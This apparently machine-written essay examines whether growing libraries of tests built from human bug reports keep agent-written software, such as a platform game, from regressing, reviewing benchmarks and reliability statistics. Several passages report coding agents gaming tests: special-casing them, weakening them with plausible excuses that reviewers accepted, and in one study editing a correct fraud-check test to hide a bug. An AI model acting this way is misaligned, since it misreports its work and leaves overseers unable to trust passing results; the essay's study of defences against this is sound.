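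Locking the tests does not stop an agent from special-casing them, and would not have prevented any of the 55 cases that Ghosh recorded. It also means that when the specification changes, the agent doing the work can't update the old tests. Somebody else then has to approve the edits, or the agent will keep failing outdated tests.

### Tests the agent cannot see

An agent can hardly special-case a test it knows nothing about. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming fell almost to zero. But the agents also solved fewer of the tasks that could be solved without gaming, because a test is one of the clearest descriptions of what the code should do. An agent that learns only that "test 214 failed" has to guess what went wrong.

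Several systems partly hide the tests from the coding agent. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a repair agent that receives the output of a failed test but not the test's code, and can revise its work up to five times. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a testing agent that sends the coding agent written feedback and the names of the failed tests. For the bridge, such feedback might read, "On level two, the hero fell when the bridge reversed." The agent can start a repair from that, but each message also reveals part of the test, and enough messages reveal most of what the team wanted to hide.

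A team can't keep tests built from human corrections completely secret, because the agent has to know the complaint to repair the fault, and the complaint describes the test. The team can still show the agent the reported case and hide similar ones. For example, the agent sees the test for the bridge on level two but not the tests with other platforms, speeds and levels. It then has a concrete example to work from, but a repair that works only for that example fails the hidden tests. StrongDM's hidden scenarios serve a similar purpose.

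The opposite approach, showing the agent more tests, has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible ones. For the database, the gap between the visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 percentage points to 9. For the C compiler, it grew by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy more demands on tightly connected code. A team that uses hidden tests must also store them outside the project and replace any it shows the agent to explain a failure.

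### A separate author for the tests

The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues suggests that whoever has just written the code should not write the test. Sion and April (2026) tested this in *Who Verifies the Builder?* on three small services with 46 planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and tests for it. Another session of the same model, started without context from that work, wrote tests from the specification and then added more after reading the code. On average, the second session's tests detected 95.4% of the faults, while the tests written with the code detected 85.1%.

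The builder had implemented the tricky requirements correctly but had not written tests for them. Tests that the second session wrote before it saw the code caught most of the faults that only that session found. The two sets of tests gave the same result on 34 of the 46 faults, so the comparison depends on the other 12.

Using a different company's model brought no benefit. Tests by GPT-5.5 detected 85.1% of the faults, the same share as the builder's own tests. The study included only one such model, so it is unclear whether that model was simply weaker at this task. Still, the result counts against an objection in Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, that a builder and a judge of the same kind share blind spots. They may well share some, but in this study a fresh session removed more of them than a change of company did.

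Some practitioners advise the reverse. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) recommends having the model write tests in the same context as the feature, saying that this gives better tests and often uncovers a bug. An agent that still has its work in context may well notice a mistake while testing it. If it doesn't, the tests inherit the mistake, which is the case Konstantinou and colleagues studied. A team can let the agent test its own work and still have a fresh session write the test that goes into the library.

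In Sion and April's study, the second author agent used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens per service, depending on how much it did. False alarms were a more serious problem. All the finished services were correct, yet the new tests would have blocked 14 of 15 releases. Most of the tests responsible were sound, but the researchers' program had run them incorrectly, an error discovered after a builder objected. With that error fixed, the tests would still have blocked 8 of 15 releases, although under 1% of the tests were wrong. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification had left open.

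In a correction library, the separate test author should receive the correction and the commands for controlling the game, but not the repair. If the correction doesn't say whether a bullet should stop at a shield, the test author can ask the person who complained to settle it before writing the test. In Sion and April's study, test authors who worked from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. On the service with deliberate gaps, the builder never raised any of the points that these test authors asked about.

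### Reviewing every change to a test

A team that locks tests still needs a way to change them and someone to review each change, though this may be less work than it sounds. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests in Java projects and found that those made with agents more often added tests, whereas those made without agents more often modified or deleted existing ones. The comparison doesn't distinguish honest edits from edits that weaken tests. But if a team lets agents add tests freely and reviews only edits and deletions, it will interrupt them less often than if it reviewed every test change.

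Agents may also fail to write a test at all. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that agents changed the tests in only 49.6% of the pull requests in which they changed code under test. When a repair responds to a human correction, the outer program can refuse it unless it includes a new test.

Models can do part of the reviewing. In Ghosh's study, a model that read the records of each session identified all 55 cases of gaming and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, though in three of those five the agent had in fact adapted its code to fit a faulty test. On the larger projects that Zhong and colleagues used, model reviewers caught only 42% to 65% of cases. Some agents had defended the change with a plausible reason, such as compatibility with older versions, and the reviewer accepted it, as a person in a hurry might have.

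Reviewing how the agent worked, as well as the code it delivered, has helped in training. The Qwen Team combined this kind of review with a filter for badly designed tasks. The share of benchmark tasks that its model solved illegitimately dropped from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A team that buys its model can't retrain it, but can still reject work from sessions in which the agent took a shortcut.

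The outer program can do part of the review itself by running every edited test on the old faulty version again, as in the fail-then-pass check. If the test now passes there, the edit has removed the protection the player asked for, whatever reason the agent gave. This takes one extra test run and no human attention. The old version may not start after a large rewrite, in which case an agent has to put the old fault back into the current code, much as Charoosaei and colleagues did to follow their faults through later versions. The rerun covers only the case in the original complaint, so it would not detect an agent deleting the checks for other levels and platforms. A human needs to review edits that remove those checks.

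## Does a growing set of tests reduce breakage in agent-written code?

There appears to be no published controlled study comparing how much breaks when agents build the same software with and without a library of tests built from human corrections. One may have been missed, since so many papers on coding agents are published, but for now the answer has to come from studies of related questions.

Some researchers have counted how often agents break working features without a regression test library. Others have given agents more information about tests or past faults and measured the effect. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Sharma measured how well agents follow instructions, but an agent can follow its instructions and still break the game.

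### How often agents break working features

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in 34 open-source projects. In each task, an agent develops one feature in two to eight stages. In the drawing program Excalidraw, for example, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later for connectors that reroute when somebody drags a shape.

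At every stage, tests check the new requirement, all the earlier ones and what the project could do before the task began. Each new test had to fail on the previous stage's reference version and pass on the current one.

Twelve models released between July and September 2026 attempted every task under three conditions, for a total of 2,196 runs. In the first, the agent received all the requirements at once and worked in a single session. In the second, it received the requirements in stages. The third also used stages but added corrections. When the code failed a stage's tests, a separate model described up to two visible problems in plain language, and the agent had at most two attempts to fix them before it received the next requirement.

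| | All 12 models | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, all requirements at once | 40.3% | 59.0% | 27.9% |
| Tasks completed, requests in stages | 51.6% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| Tasks completed, stages and corrections | 64.1% | 72.1% | 63.9% |
| Working requirements that later failed (with corrections) | 73 of 642 (11.4%) | 0 of 57 | 13 of 46 |

Corrections raised completion by about 12 percentage points, but they also gave the agents extra attempts and used 47% more tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the corrections and how much from the extra attempts. Single runs also vary a lot by chance. In 119 cases, a model completed a task with corrections available but failed it without them, yet in 57 of these the successful run had never received a correction. Chance can affect results in either condition, so the average gain is more trustworthy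 than any single case.

Corrections seldom led to a complete repair. After being told what was wrong, agents got everything requested so far working in only 113 of 733 failed stages (15.4%). Nine TypeScript tasks lower this figure considerably, accounting for 354 of the failed stages but only 14 of the recoveries. The recovery rate for all the other tasks was still only 26%.

Poor testing contributed to the failures. In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent hadn't tried the feature as a user would, or had tested a substitute for it. For example, one agent tested an internal function while the live service kept using the old code.

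The 11.4% regression rate in the table is the figure most relevant to a correction library. The rate varied greatly between models, from more than a quarter for Grok to no regressions in 57 cases for Astra. Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 5%, and it broke working behaviour twice in cases outside this count.

In one of Grok's runs, on the chat program NextChat, the agent repaired the first stage after a correction, then introduced a crash while revising the second. It added features through four more stages while the crash remained. At the end, one of the six requirements worked.

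### What a library could have changed

FeatureLoop's evaluators kept the tests hidden from the agents, and a failing test never blocked a change. The benchmark therefore measures the need for a regression test library better than the effect of having one, though its figures allow a rough estimate of that effect.

Each of the 73 lost requirements had a test that passed at one stage and failed at a later one, so a library holding those tests would have caught every loss. In the NextChat run, it would have blocked the change that caused the crash and preserved the repaired first stage. Grok would still have had to get the second stage right, and the low recovery rate suggests it might have stayed stuck there.

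Preventing regressions would have helped agents complete few additional tasks. Feng and colleagues examined all 263 failed runs with corrections and gave a regression as the main cause in 13. If a library had turned all 13 into successes, completion would have risen from 64.1% to 65.8%. The possible gain may be somewhat larger, because the researchers classified each run by the earliest mistake that explained its failure, and runs classified under other causes could also contain a later regression. But in most of the failed runs, some requested behaviour never worked properly, and a regression test can't protect a feature that doesn't work yet.

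The tasks were also short. A game that an agent extends every night for a year has far more working behaviour that could break than a feature with eight stages.

### Small risks over many rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers longer stretches of development, using 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects. An average of 233 days and 71 recorded changes separate the older version from the newer one. Agents started from the older version and tried to make the code pass the newer version's tests. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent read the failing tests and wrote at most five requirements, and another changed the code to meet them.

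Most of the 18 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both from the Claude Opus series, did so for more than half. These results date from March 2026. Newer models consistently did better than older ones from the same company, so current models would probably do better.

A modest risk in each round is enough to produce such figures. Suppose a task takes all 20 rounds and each round has the same risk of a regression. A model that finishes a quarter of its tasks without a regression has a 6.7% chance of breaking something in any given round (1 − 0.25^(1/20) ≈ 0.067). For a model that finishes half its tasks without one, the chance is 3.4%. At 3.4%, an agent that works on a game once a night would break something about once a month.

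Every run in SWE-CI had tests, so there is no comparison group without them. Failing tests guided the next round of work, but Chen and colleagues describe no step that rejects a change for breaking a test that used to pass. Their results are a reason for caution about tests that only report faults. They don't show how much requiring tests to pass before a merge would help, since an agent whose change is rejected may repair it or may make no further progress. SlopCodeBench, covered in the section on missed faults, looks at how repeated changes affect the quality of the code.

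### Showing the agent which tests matter

A merge check finds a regression after the agent has stopped working. The agent could find it sooner by running the relevant tests as it works, if it knew which ones to run. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) introduces a tool that identifies those tests for the agent.

The tool reads a Python project and records which functions call each other, which files import others and which tests exercise which code. It then lists the relevant tests for each source file in a text file. In the platform game, an agent that had changed the physics code would look up the physics file, find the bridge test among those listed, run it and fix anything the change had broken before submitting it. The instructions for this are 20 lines long.

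Alonso and colleagues tried the approach on 100 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model, compressed to run on consumer hardware. They ran it with three kinds of prompt. The first was an ordinary prompt, the second gave general instructions to write tests before code, and the third combined test-first instructions with the list of relevant tests.

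| | Ordinary prompt | Told to test first | Told to test first, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously passing tests that broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Reports with no patch | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Bugs fixed | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Broken tests, leaving out five bad cases | 156 of 8,491 (1.8%) | 112 of 7,035 (1.6%) | 143 of 8,214 (1.7%) |

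Compared with the ordinary prompt, the general instruction increased breakage by more than half, and the list cut it by 70%. Alonso and colleagues suggest that breakage increased because the long instructions took up context the small model needed for the project's code, and because they encouraged it to attempt larger changes without knowing which tests those changes might break. A current model with a much larger context may not have this problem.

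The last row of the table suggests that the 70% reduction is fragile. Alonso and colleagues list five bug reports on which at least one group broke a very large number of tests. Without those five, the three groups broke almost the same share of tests. On one of the five, the agent with the list broke 12 tests, while the agent with the ordinary prompt broke all 322. On the other four, the agent with the list submitted nothing.

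Leaving out the worst cases after seeing the results is harsh on a tool meant to prevent them, and submitting nothing does less harm than breaking a whole project. Still, the main result depends on five reports out of 100, the researchers ran no significance tests, and the share of patches that broke something did not fall. They later tried the tool with another small model on 25 reports. The agent broke no tests with or without the tool, and it fixed eight bugs with the tool and six without it.

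All three groups worked in projects with the same existing tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether adding tests reduces breakage. It does suggest that a team with an existing library could make an easy improvement by recording beside each test which parts of the code it exercises. If the agent overlooks an entry, the merge check still runs its test.

### Ten games of Snake

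An agent can also miss a failure because the check runs on a server whose results it can't see. Software teams usually have a shared pipeline, a series of automatic checks that run on a server whenever somebody uploads a change. CircleCI's *We Let an AI Agent Say 'I Passed.' Was It Actually Good?* describes ten attempts by an agent to build the same Snake game in February 2026. In five, the outer program gave the agent the pipeline's results at the start of each round. In the other five, the agent had only the tests on its own machine.

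All ten games were playable and passed their local tests. All five games built with pipeline results passed the shared pipeline at the end, but only one of the five built without them did. The agents that could see the results fixed all 12 failures that came up, without human help.

The failures in this comparison were formatting errors that no player would notice. The agent used single quotation marks where the project's rules required double ones. The agents with pipeline results also did not mark their work as ready until the pipeline passed, so a result of five out of five was nearly guaranteed once they finished. CircleCI, which sells the pipeline service, suggests that putting the formatting rules in the prompt might have prevented the most common failure. A third group given those rules would have been useful for comparing a check with a written instruction.

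CircleCI's *What Snake Games Have Taught Us About Shipping with AI Agents* (2026) reports more substantial problems in May. Five further builds passed on the developer's computer but failed on a remote machine set up like the pipeline. The causes included missing files and an error that stopped the full project from compiling. The agents made three or four repairs in each build, and every saved change then passed. This time the test had no comparison group without the feedback.

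Agents did far better here than in FeatureLoop, where they repaired about one failed stage in six. The kind of fault probably explains much of the gap. A message about quotation marks gives the file and the fix, but when a user reports that a connector stays in its old position, the agent has to find out why. Most human corrections resemble the connector report, so CircleCI's perfect record is a poor guide to how well agents will handle failed tests in a correction library.

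### Written records instead of tests

A team might avoid much of the work of maintaining a test library if agents could keep software working by reading records of past faults. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that relies heavily on such records. In each round, one agent writes a plan, another changes the code, and a third tests the result but cannot alter it. The tester's findings go into a report, which the planning agent uses in the next round to list the faults to repair and the working behaviour to preserve.

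Passing the tester's findings to the planner improved the finished software. With GPT-5.5, three rounds of this loop scored an average of 71.5 out of 100 across 45 game-building tasks. The score fell to 65.2 without the findings, and to 58.2 when the researchers removed the planner and tester and told one coding agent to keep developing and testing. Each setup was run only once per game, but the loop with findings beat the loop without them on all 45. The score covers mechanics, content and appearance, so it doesn't measure how often features broke during development.

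In a longer project, the loop used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to build a first-person shooter called Fusepoint over 70 rounds. People intervened only to restore failed network connections. The agents recorded 81 issues and had closed 65 of them by the end. They reopened 17 issues because a later change had broken behaviour that the tester had already verified. Between 65 and 81 issues must have been closed at least once, so between 21% and 26% of the repaired faults came back.

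Yan and colleagues describe written issues and evidence, but no growing set of tests that every version had to pass. Fusepoint is a single game with no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the 17 faults such tests would have prevented. But each fault was known and had a known repair, so each is a natural candidate for a regression test.

Smaller experiments also give reasons to doubt that notes are enough. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested whether agents consult notes on their own. In one run, the agent could search a store containing four relevant notes but never used it in 114 turns. Agents did engage with the notes when the outer program put them directly into the context.

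Giving agents a record of a failed repair may not help them much when they try again. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) covers 181 failed attempts to repair real Python bugs. Agents retried the repairs with different kinds of records of what had gone wrong. Success rates were slightly higher with every kind of record, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

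Notes can even do damage. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a constructed case in which an agent spent ten sessions updating tests that had fallen behind the code and saved a note about the pattern. Agents with such notes then met a real bug in a file they had no permission to edit. In all 12 runs, they changed a correct test to hide the bug. In one case, the altered test required the program to ignore a payment with a single sign of fraud. Agents without the notes did this in none of 12 runs. Locking the tests would have prevented the damage.

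### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test could start with three copies of the same unfinished game, each assigned to an agent with the same model, list of features to add and token budget. When someone reports a bug, such as the hero falling through a bridge, all three agents would receive the report and fix the bug. The copies would differ only in what remains after the repair.

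| Copy | What the loop keeps after the repair | What happens if the fault returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A locked test that has passed the fail-then-pass check | The merge check rejects the change |
| Notes | The complaint and the expected result, inserted into every later session | The agent may notice and repair it |
| Neither | Only the repaired code | The fault stays until somebody complains again |

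Agents in all three copies should be free to write ordinary tests. Otherwise the experiment would compare a correction library with having no tests. The copies need equal budgets because a rejected change leads to another attempt, and extra attempts alone can improve the software. In a fourth copy, the agent could see the library's results without having any changes blocked, which would separate the benefit of seeing the results from the benefit of requiring the tests to pass before a merge.

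The three games will become different as the agents work, so players would find different faults and ask for different things. A fixed list of possible complaints would keep the comparison fair, with each complaint going only to copies that have the fault. Feng and colleagues used a similar arrangement. A smaller trial with real players, who wouldn't know which copy they had, could then check whether the result holds for the complaints that people make themselves.

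The library's own tests can't provide the score, because the copy that uses them can't ship a version that fails them. Separate evaluators should write hidden tests of three kinds of behaviour:

- corrected faults in new situations, such as the moving bridge on level five;
- working features that nobody has complained about;
- newly requested features, since an agent that keeps failing old tests may finish less new work.

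*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) offers a precedent for the structure, with every task run under all three of its conditions and two repetitions of each. A study of regressions would need to be large. Suppose that 11.4% of corrected behaviours break again without a library, as in FeatureLoop, and that the library halves this to 5.7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of corrected behaviours needed in each group is

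n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 370,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This assumes that the faults are independent. In practice, one careless change to the physics code can break ten features at once, so the experiment would need more cases than this, spread over dozens of projects. A model like Astra, which lost none of its 57 working requirements, would also need much longer projects before there were enough regressions to compare.

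If the copy with tests did better only on the corrected faults, the library would be preventing known faults from returning but adding little to general reliability. If notes did as well as tests, a team could use notes and save the machine time that the tests take. If the hero still fell through the bridge on level five while every test passed, the team would need to write broader tests before adding more.

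## What does a passing library prove?

If every test in a correction library passes, the recorded failures do not occur on the tested inputs in the tested environment. This assumes that the tests are correct, repeatable and unaltered, and that the outer program ran them. If any of these assumptions is false, a fault that a player complained about can return while the library still reports success. The table shows how this could happen with the test for the moving bridge.

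| Condition | How the hero can still fall through the bridge |
|---|---|
| The input is one that the test uses | The hero stands still in the test, but a player jumps just as the bridge turns |
| The environment is the tested one | The test runs at 60 frames a second, but a player's laptop manages 20, so the bridge moves three times as far between collision checks |
| The test is correct | The test looks only at where the hero is after two seconds, when the game has already put the hero back on the bridge |
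| The test is repeatable | The bridge starts at a random position, and the fault appears from only some of them |
| The test is unaltered | An agent has raised the permitted gap between hero and bridge from 2 pixels to 200 |
| The test runs | Somebody renamed the test file, so the test program skipped it and reported no failures |

The first two rows describe limits on what a passing library proves, and a team can extend those limits only by testing more inputs and environments. The other four describe defects in the library. A program can guard against the last two by comparing the test files with a stored copy and checking that the expected number of tests ran, but somebody still has to judge whether a test is correct.

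The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends stating claims of dependability explicitly, since no system is dependable in every respect and in all circumstances.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that he allowed exceptions in the same essay. A passing test shows that the program works for the input tested, and if there are finitely many inputs, a team can test them all. With six weapons, for example, there are 36 ways to fire one weapon after another. Testing all 36 rules out the piercing-bullet fault for every pair, though not for longer sequences of shots.

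### Why real complaints are a good place to start

Some faults cause failures far more often than others, and users tend to run into the frequent ones first. So a library built from complaints starts with the faults that affect the most people.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reproduces data from an experiment that shows how much the first few repairs can achieve. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the experimenters removed one bug, on 0.26% after three, and on 0.08% after six. This improvement came entirely from the repairs, though a library would help preserve it.

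Faults that nobody has met may not be worth looking for. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A week spent finding one of those would make no difference a player could notice. Rare faults matter more when a single failure does great harm, such as wiping a customer's records, or when attackers search for them.

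The same pattern means that each further correction tends to improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it as it failed. After 40 failures, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130 failures it was 1,054 units, but reaching that point had taken nearly twelve times as much total testing as reaching the 40th failure.

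Repairs can also introduce new faults, which a library usually misses. Littlewood and Strigini write that reliability in some large systems eventually levels off because another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

### The HGD critique

In *The HGD Algorithm*, the blogger idozuk argues that this kind of process is bound to fail. HGD stands for "human gradient descent", after the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. The essay is about conversational agents, and its example is an agent that phones people about cars. A call succeeds if the customer agrees to talk to a human salesperson.

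The team sorts the recorded calls into successes and failures. It turns every exchange in a successful call into a regression test, so that later versions keep replying as well as before. For the failed calls, people look for patterns in the errors, write better replies and add them to the tests. They then adjust the agent, usually by editing its instructions, until it passes. As idozuk points out, this guarantees only that the agent won't fail on "those specific examples" again.

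idozuk gives three reasons why the process fails, and they apply to code to different degrees. One is that people are bad at inferring patterns from large amounts of data. This matters less for code, because a player has to point out only one fault and an agent can then trace it to a particular line. A sales agent's model has no such line to inspect. The difficulty returns when a team widens a test, since somebody has to guess how far the complaint extends.

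Another reason is that early mistakes change what follows. If the sales agent opens a call slightly differently, the conversation may never reach the exchange that a test covers. idozuk cites a result that the error in such processes grows with the square of the conversation's length, so a call five times as long can accumulate 25 times the error. Code is easier to test in this respect, because a test can replay a whole sequence from a fixed starting point, but games have a similar problem. Suppose a test replays recorded key presses that bring the hero to the bridge just as it turns. If a designer makes the hero run faster, the same key presses bring the hero there too early, and the test may pass without recreating the conditions for the fault.

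The essay's main objection is that the tests trap the agent in a local minimum, a state that no small change improves even though a very different version would be better. Getting to that version would mean making many good replies worse, which would fail the tests. Each new test also rules out more changes, until people can no longer find an edit that improves the agent and passes every test.

This applies less to most code. One set of instructions shapes everything a sales agent says, but a programmer can usually change how bullets work without touching the bridges. The sales team's tests also preserve every exchange in a successful call, whether or not it helped persuade the customer, while a correction library covers only behaviour that somebody complained about. SQLite's developers have added thousands of tests for reported bugs and still change the program regularly. Even for conversational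 agents, idozuk offers no measurements showing that the process stalls.

A test library makes a design harder to change when many of its tests depend on one early decision. If 300 tests give positions in pixels on a flat screen, making the game three-dimensional will break them all, even if players would prefer the new version. The team then has to rewrite or retire those tests together, and someone has to check that every old complaint that still matters has a test.

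idozuk's point about specific examples applies to code in full. Suppose a payroll clerk reports wrong overtime pay for three employees in turn, and each time an agent adds a special case for that employee's contract. All three tests pass, and the fourth employee's pay is still wrong.

### Why a perfect pass rate says little about reliability

Reliability depends on how people use the software as well as on which inputs work. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, define it as

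μ = Σ D(x) · φ(P(x)),

where D(x) is the share of real use that input x accounts for, P(x) is the program's output for that input, and φ is 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. An input that makes up 2% of use therefore adds two percentage points to the reliability if it works and nothing if it fails. A passing library shows that φ is 1 for some inputs, but it gives no information about D.

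The tested inputs are also a poor sample of real use. They come from failures that a player noticed and reported. A player who quits after a crash without reporting it adds no test to the library.

The agents have changed the code until it passes every test in the library, and a version that fails one can't ship. Every released version therefore has a 100% pass rate, however often the game fails in other situations. A game with 500 passing tests could still crash in one session out of five for a reason that nobody has reported.

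*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applies the same caution to records of agents at work. Its checking methods found no failures in 49 of the recorded runs, but it does not count those runs as compliant, because each method looks only for particular failures. It also declines to estimate a failure rate, because the runs were clustered by task and nobody knew how often each kind of task occurs in real use.

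### What 3,000 sessions without a failure would show

A team that wants to estimate a failure rate can sample sessions of ordinary play. Suppose each session fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n sessions all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

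If 3,000 sessions pass without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1% or higher, all 3,000 sessions would pass at most about 5% of the time. One failure in the 3,000 would raise that upper limit to about 0.16%.

The result depends on how the team collects the sessions:

- They must resemble real play. If exercising agents play all 3,000, the limit applies to the way agents play. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.
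- They must be independent. Thirty people who each play 100 sessions provide less information than 3,000 people who play once, because each person tends to repeat the same habits.
- Somebody or something must recognise every failure. If the observer misses half of them at random, the limit doubles to 0.2%.
- The game must stay the same. A repair creates a new version, and strictly speaking the count then starts again from zero.

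The last requirement is hard to meet when agents release a new version every night, because all 3,000 sessions have to fit into one day. Agents exercising the software in parallel might manage this, but a small game may not have enough players. The team could also count sessions from earlier versions if the latest change was small, but it would then be relying on a judgement that the change introduced no new faults.

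A failure-rate limit ten times lower takes ten times as many sessions, so a limit of 0.01% takes 30,000. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, can reduce this number by combining sampling with logical analysis of the code. In one of their examples, the program can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of use. The tool proves that all smaller inputs are safe, then samples only the larger ones, so each run is about 176 times as informative. On some programs, the tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

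DiSE currently works on programs whose inputs are whole numbers, each with a known distribution. A platform game is far from that, but a function that calculates overtime pay might qualify.

### Estimating how many complaints will be new

A library can't supply a failure rate, but a team can use the corrections behind it to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If a team has collected n corrections and f₁ kinds of fault appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next correction is of a new kind is about f₁/n. With 200 corrections and 60 kinds seen exactly once, the chance is about 30%.

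Of the 200 corrections, 60 are the only ones of their kind, so each of those would have been the first of its kind even if it had arrived last. The next correction should behave much like one chosen at random from the 200, so it has about a 30% chance of being of a new kind.

The method has little systematic error. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives an upper limit of about one percentage point for a sample of 200. Chance causes more error than this. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the mean squared error is less than 1/n, so with 200 corrections the estimate will typically be within about seven percentage points of the true value.

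The 30% is a share of corrections, not sessions. If players report a fault once in every 50 sessions, 10,000 sessions produce about 200 reports, and another 10,000 sessions with the same version should produce about 60 reports of new kinds of fault, or 0.6% of sessions. A team that knows only the 30% can't tell how often players run into new kinds of fault.

### Testing as a search for species

Böhme compares testing to ecologists' surveys of rainforest insects. A survey that finds many species only once has probably missed many others. It has probably missed few if nearly every insect caught belongs to a species already recorded several times.

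In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL generated inputs for libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images. Each distinct path through the code counted as a species. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

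A fuzzing run that finds no crashes still gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause one. An input that crashes the program would have to take a path not yet seen, so the chance of a crash is no higher than the chance of finding a new path. The limit covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the monitoring software can detect.

A game team could do something similar by having a bot play at random and log each combination of level, object and action it encounters. If many combinations appear only once in the log, the bot has probably missed many more. The log would also provide far more data than complaints.

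### Why changing software strains the estimate

The Good–Turing method assumes that each observation is an independent draw from the same source. In Böhme's version, the probability of each species must stay roughly constant during testing. The fuzzer AFL partly violates this assumption because it favours variations on inputs that have already triggered new behaviour. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate across six programs and the equivalent of 8.2 months of fuzzing.

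A correction library breaks the rule more seriously, because each correction is meant to eliminate one kind of fault. If the team repairs every known fault and adds no new ones, nobody will complain about the old kinds again, so the next correction will certainly be for a new kind of fault. The 30% applied to the version that players were using when they made the 200 complaints. The team can still use it to forecast the effect of the repairs, which should reduce complaints to about 30% of their previous rate.

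Even this forecast can fail when one fault hides others. If most players fall through the bridge on level two, hardly anyone sees level three. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) argue in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that the estimate automatically covers the hidden faults, since only users who get past the first fault can reach them. That is true until the team repairs the bridge. Then many more players reach a level that few people have tested, and the earlier complaints are little help in predicting what they will find.

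The researchers also call f₁/n a conservative upper bound on the share of users who will encounter an undiscovered defect, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true value 7.7%, but the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 57% of the samples. The simulation treats every observation as an encounter with a bug, so its percentages are shares of encounters rather than of users.

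The way a team keeps its records can make the estimate meaningless. If the library holds one test per fault, every kind appears exactly once and f₁/n is always 100%, so the team has to count every complaint, including duplicates. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against public bug archives because most bugs appear there once, however many people met them, and recommend automatic reports from users' machines instead. The team also needs a consistent definition of a kind. If it files "falls through the bridge on level two" and "falls through the bridge on level five" as separate kinds, it will have more kinds seen only once, and a higher estimate, than if it treats them as one.

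Quick repairs cause a related problem, because a fault that an agent fixes within the hour has no time to attract a second complaint. Lee and Gupta (1988), in *Estimating Residual Fault Hitting Rates by Recapture Sampling*, describe a remedy in which programmers who fix a fault leave a counter in the code to record each time the old fault would have occurred. In the shooting game, the launch code could add one to a counter whenever an ordinary bullet reuses an object whose piercing field is still on, then turn the field off. The team would learn how common the fault was without anyone seeing it again. Lee and Gupta knew of no published data from software that used such counters. An agent could easily add one with each repair.

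Because the assumptions fail in so many ways, 30% is best read as a sign that many kinds of fault probably remain. A change in the figure between two versions may be more informative than the figure itself, if the team collected and sorted the complaints the same way for both.

### The limits for very high reliability

A failure in 0.1% of sessions may be acceptable for a game, but aircraft regulators require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours. Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low in any practical length of time.

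Littlewood and Strigini work out what a period without failures shows to somebody who starts with no other evidence. If software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion. Strong prior evidence would shorten the observation needed, but that evidence would have to supply most of the confidence.

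Butler and Finelli calculate the test time for a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time between failures would be about 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

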